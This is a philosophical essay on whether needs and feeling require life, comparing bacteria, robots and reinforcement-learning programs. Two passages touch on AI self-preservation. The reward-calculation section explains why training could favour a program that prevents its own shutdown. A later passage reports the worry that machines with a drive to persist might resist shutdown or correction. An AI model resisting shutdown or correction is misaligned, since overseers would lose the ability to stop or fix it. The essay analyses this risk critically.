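Jonas published his critique in 1952 and reprinted it in *The Phenomenon of Life*. In Sachs's reconstruction (*Naturalized Teleology*, 2022), Jonas begins with a torpedo steered by a human pilot, and the purpose is the pilot's. If engineers replace her with a device that does the same steering, the device cannot hold off its own decay any better than the rest of the torpedo can, and Jonas sees no reason to think it has taken over her purpose. The torpedo as a whole has not taken it over either, because it is still a tool that someone uses to sink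 ships. Animals act because they need things, and Jonas thought that no amount of feedback constitutes a need.

The replacement does not prove this by itself. If the engineers had put in a second pilot, she would have had a purpose, so the conclusion depends on what the new part is like. The stronger point is that the torpedo's existence does not depend on its success. If it hits the ship it explodes, and if it misses it may lie on the seabed more or less intact. A *Pseudomonas* cell that bursts to poison its rivals also destroys itself, but its activity had kept it in existence until then, and nothing the torpedo does ever has that effect.

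### Explaining the difference without concern

Jonas concluded that natural science has no room for purposes and that we know about them from being alive ourselves. Sachs thinks Jonas was right about the torpedo but wrong about science, because the organizational account can explain the difference.

Sachs uses a version of Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio's account, in which the parts that maintain one another are "constraints", structures that channel the flow of energy and matter through the cell. He finds both halves of Jonas's needful freedom in this account. The closed loop of constraints gives the cell some independence from its surroundings, and its need for energy and matter makes it dependent on them.

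The torpedo also contains a loop, but that loop carries information about the target through a structure that stays as the factory made it, whereas the cell's loop makes the structure it runs through. Rosenblueth and colleagues could not have found this difference by comparing inputs with outputs. When they compared the insides of organisms and machines, they mentioned proteins and metals, and how each conducts electricity, but not that organisms produce their own parts.

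Sachs's explanation of why a cell has needs and a torpedo has none seems a good one. How fully it answers Jonas depends on a distinction Hverven and Netland draw between two claims about organisms. The first is that an organism's activity is for the sake of the organism itself. The second is that this purpose is in some way manifest to the organism, so that it has a concerned point of view. Sachs's explanation supports the first claim but gives no reason to think that the cell is concerned about anything, so it doesn't show that things matter to the cell.

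The account does not require the loop to be made of any particular material, so it supports Jonas's objection that torpedoes and similar machines have nothing at stake, but it does not show that this is true of every possible machine.

### A program, a robot and a bacterium

Engineers often train programs by reinforcement learning, in which the program receives numerical rewards and the training procedure adjusts it to collect more of them. The quantity to maximize is usually

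$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_t,$$

where *r*<sub>*t*</sub> is the reward at step *t*, and *γ*, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a program gets a reward of 1 at every step and the discount factor *γ* is 0.99. If it runs forever, the total is 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. If someone switches it off after ten steps, the total is about 9.6. So if the program can influence whether it keeps running, training will favour whatever prevents the shutdown. The program loses only reward when it is shut down, though its behaviour might look to an onlooker like a will to live. More reward counts as success only because the programmers set up the training that way. If they put a minus sign in front of every reward, training would favour getting switched off as soon as possible.

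Changing a bacterium's behavior would not change what is good for it. A geneticist might alter *E. coli* so that it swam away from sugar, but starving would still be bad for it.

A robot that has to keep its battery charged falls somewhere in between. Its designers decide whether it monitors the battery, but they cannot make it run without charge, so its need for charge in order to run is a real fact. But the idea that it ought to keep running comes from people. And as the earlier calculation of survival times showed, a robot that runs flat can start again later, while a starved cell falls apart.

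Some robots have "needs" that are even less connected to what keeps them running. In *Human-Robot Mutual Learning through Affective-Linguistic Interaction and Differential Outcomes Training* (2024), a robot called Reachy has variables named thirst, hunger and curiosity. Each has a set point, and Reachy acts on whichever variable is furthest from its set point. "Hunger" is just the name of a number, whereas an empty battery would stop the robot.

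| System | What sets the standard | What failure costs it | Whether it feels anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program trained to maximize reward | The people who choose the rewards | A lower total | Seeking reward is no evidence that it does |
| Robot that recharges itself | People want it to keep running, and physics determines what that takes | It stops, but someone can restart it | Recharging is no evidence that it does |
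| Bacterium | On the organizational account, the cell's own self-production | It breaks down for good | Disputed, and its swimming is weak evidence |

The bacterium has much more to lose than the program or the robot. That is a reason to say that it has needs and they don't, or that they have needs only in a weaker sense. It is not a reason to say that the bacterium feels anything, unless having needs is enough for feeling.

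### Machines with something to lose

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) argue that engineers should give machines something to lose. They object that when people define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, they don't ask whose goals those are. They propose machines whose overriding goal is to preserve themselves by homeostasis, the regulation of internal states within the limits that survival requires. They draw on soft robotics, which uses flexible materials, and cite work on electronic skin that can locate damage and on materials that repair themselves.

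The proposal fits Damasio's view that feelings express the condition of the body. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* quotes Man and Damasio as saying that today's robots cannot experience their internal states "in a mental space". The new machines would have "equivalents to feeling". That phrase could mean experiences, or only signals that do for a robot what pain does for an animal. Engineers can test whether they have built the signals, but Man and Damasio would need a further argument to show that the signals were experiences.

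Man then tried the idea in software with Damasio and Hartmut Neven of Google. In *Need is All You Need* (2022), they trained a neural network to recognize handwritten digits and let the digits affect its learning rate, the amount by which it changes after each example. Digits from 5 to 9 could raise the rate, and digits from 0 to 4 could lower it. At regular intervals, such as every 100 digits, the network accepted or refused the current digit's effect. To choose, it simulated retraining itself on recent digits at both the current rate and the changed one, then kept the rate that gave better accuracy. A network that misread a digit would also misjudge its effect, so mistakes could leave the network less able to learn.

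The experimenters then kept swapping labels, so that, for example, pictures of zeros counted as nines and nines as zeros. Without swaps, an ordinary network with a fixed learning rate did slightly better than the vulnerable one. With 500 swaps per pass through the data, the ordinary network fell almost to chance, while the vulnerable one kept improving. The vulnerable network raised its learning rate when labels changed quickly, but tended not to lower it again when the changes slowed.

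Vulnerability may not explain how well Man and colleagues' network performed. They compared it with one network whose learning rate never changed and another whose rate changed at random, but not with one trained using Adam, a standard method that adjusts the size of each change during training. A network that adjusted its learning rate sensibly, with nothing at risk, might have done as well or better.

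Man and colleagues say the network isn't maximizing an arbitrary reward, and that the object "is simply to keep playing the game". They have a point, because the network's condition affects its later decisions, which in turn affect its condition. But the network chooses its learning rate by how accurately it reads digits, which is what the designers wanted. A poor choice makes it learn badly but doesn't make it fall apart, and it can recover by accepting a different digit later.

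Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, simulated pairs of agents that needed food. In the simplest version, each agent's energy is either high or low, and only one agent can reach the food. At each step it eats or passes food to its partner. Yoshida and Man define its "drive" as

$$D=-\ln P^{*}(s),$$

where *s* is the agent's energy state and *P*\* is how desirable that state is. They set *P*\* at 0.95 for high energy and 0.05 for low, so the drive is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3 when it is low. The agent earns reward in proportion to any fall in its drive, which means that eating when low earns about 2.9 units.

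Agents that could observe their partner's hunger learned to share only when the experimenters added half of the partner's drive to the agent's own, so that feeding a hungry partner earned about 1.5 units. In a harder version, the agent had to carry the food across a grid and work out its partner's state from outward signals. Pairs lasted about 2,800 steps if the agent both observed its partner and had its drive coupled to the partner's, and about 340 if it only observed.

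Yoshida and Man call the coupling "affective empathy" and describe it as feeling what another feels. In the program, the coupling consists of adding half of one number to another. The experiment is useful evidence about which designs produce helpful behaviour. But an agent could pass the food whether or not it felt anything, and the designers chose which energy state the agent would prefer.

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, including Damasio, have since set a stricter standard. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025), they call an agent mortal if it can reach a state in which it can never act again and no outside reset will restore it. Yoshida and Man's agents are not mortal by that standard, because the simulation restarts when one of them has been low on energy for too long. Christov-Moore and colleagues say that most reinforcement learning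 likewise treats the end of a run as a cue to start again. They also argue that a disembodied intelligence "has no comparable stake in its substrate", unlike an embodied agent, whose existence depends on its surroundings.

Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest that valence consists in changes in an agent's predicted ability to avoid such final states, negative when the change is for the worse and positive when it is for the better. This clearly defines functional valence, and engineers could build a system that has it. But a phone already estimates how much longer its battery will last, and lowers the estimate when someone starts a video call, and few people think the phone finds this unpleasant. Christov-Moore and colleagues would want the prediction to guide everything the agent does and learns, which a phone's estimate does not. The prediction would then have far more influence on the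 agent's behaviour, but this would not show that the agent felt it.

They acknowledge that a machine with a drive to persist might resist shutdown or correction, but they think powerful machines with no stake in the world may be more dangerous. The calculation for the reward-seeking program shows that a machine can resist shutdown without having a stake. So resistance alone is not a good reason to think a machine has something to lose.

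### Does feeling depend on life?

Anil Seth defends "biological naturalism", which ties consciousness to life. He does not think running the right program would be enough to make a machine conscious.

It is less clear how closely Seth ties consciousness to life. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (Seth, 2024) asked people to take seriously the possibility that consciousness "might depend" on our nature as living organisms. The version published the next year (Seth, 2025) argues that consciousness "depends" on that nature. He concludes that real artificial consciousness is unlikely on current trajectories, but becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain, more like a living thing, or both.

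The claim that consciousness depends on life could mean that nothing can be conscious without being alive, or that life provides something consciousness needs, which other things might provide too. Tomatoes in a field depend on the sun in the second sense, since good lamps can replace it. If life itself is necessary, a machine that closely resembled a brain but was not alive would feel nothing. On the second reading the machine might feel, and we would have to find out what life provides that consciousness needs.

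According to the critical commentary *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, Seth is open to conscious AI that is "in some relevant sense alive". On this reading, consciousness still requires life, but it is much less clear what that requirement excludes.

Several replies challenge Seth on what life provides. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Eric Schwitzgebel complains that biological naturalists often do not say exactly which property computers lack, or why it matters. On one version of the view, computers cannot become sophisticated enough in some crucial way because they lack something such as a metabolism. He finds neither that version nor the other one he considers entirely compelling.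 *Diverse Intelligence* points to hybrids of evolved and engineered material and argues that we are very unlikely to find convincing limits on what could be conscious.

David Reichert argues in *Is biology necessary for consciousness?* that Seth has no conclusive argument that consciousness is inherently biological. Reichert does not claim that AI is conscious or likely to be, and he warns against taking chatbots at their word, since their training makes them very good at playing roles.

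These are good objections to the claim that only living things can be conscious, but they are weaker against the claim that life is relevant to consciousness. The only beings we can be confident have feelings are living ones, so it would be rash to assume that life is irrelevant. But those beings all have nervous systems too, so we cannot tell from them whether life matters in itself or only because nervous systems have so far arisen only in living things.

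One can also accept biological naturalism but reject Seth's version. He relies on predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its predictions when they are wrong. In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) welcomes Seth's defence of a biological view but thinks the reliance on prediction is probably a mistake. Prediction seems an awkward foundation for a view meant to separate organisms from computers, because computers predict things too. Seth could answer that only prediction that helps keep a body alive matters, but then the distinction would depend mostly on keeping the body alive.

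Seth's claim does not support the biopsychist, either. He holds that consciousness requires life, not that every living thing feels, as the biopsychist believes. Someone can accept that feeling requires life and still think that bacteria feel nothing, just as they can accept that reading requires eyesight and still think that some creatures with eyes can't read.

### From bacteria to machines

*E. coli* needs an energy source and pursues sugar. If needing and pursuing together are not enough for feeling, then pursuing a goal without needing anything cannot be enough either. A program's steady progress towards a goal would then be no reason to think that it feels.

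This does not rule out feeling in machines, because a machine might have something a bacterium lacks. Jablonka and Ginsburg look for open-ended learning and the brain processes behind it, and a machine might one day have close counterparts of both. Someone who thinks the right computation is enough for feeling will care more about what a program computes than about whether it needs anything to survive.

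If need is enough for feeling in living things, it is still unclear whether something that is not alive can have needs of the required kind. Thompson's version of biopsychism deliberately leaves this question open. Reber and colleagues restrict sentience to organisms, so they have to explain what a machine with the same needs would lack.

The bacteria that Egbert and colleagues simulated in 2010 are a useful test because each had to keep replacing a catalyst that broke down. If needing something only requires the right pattern of dependence, these cells had needs, and a biopsychist who thinks that need is enough for feeling must accept that they felt something. Most biopsychists would probably say instead that a need requires a physical body that actually falls apart. When a simulated cell runs out of catalyst, a number in the computer's memory reaches zero, but the computer keeps running.

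That answer excludes simulations, but not a physical machine that made and replaced all its own parts and would disintegrate if it stopped. Such a machine would have norms of its own on the organizational account, and Maturana and Varela would have called it alive. On their view, only living things have needs of this kind, but it doesn't follow that engineers couldn't build one. A biopsychist who still denied that the machine felt anything would have to cite something other than its needs, such as its chemistry or its lack of ancestors, and explain why feeling depends on that.
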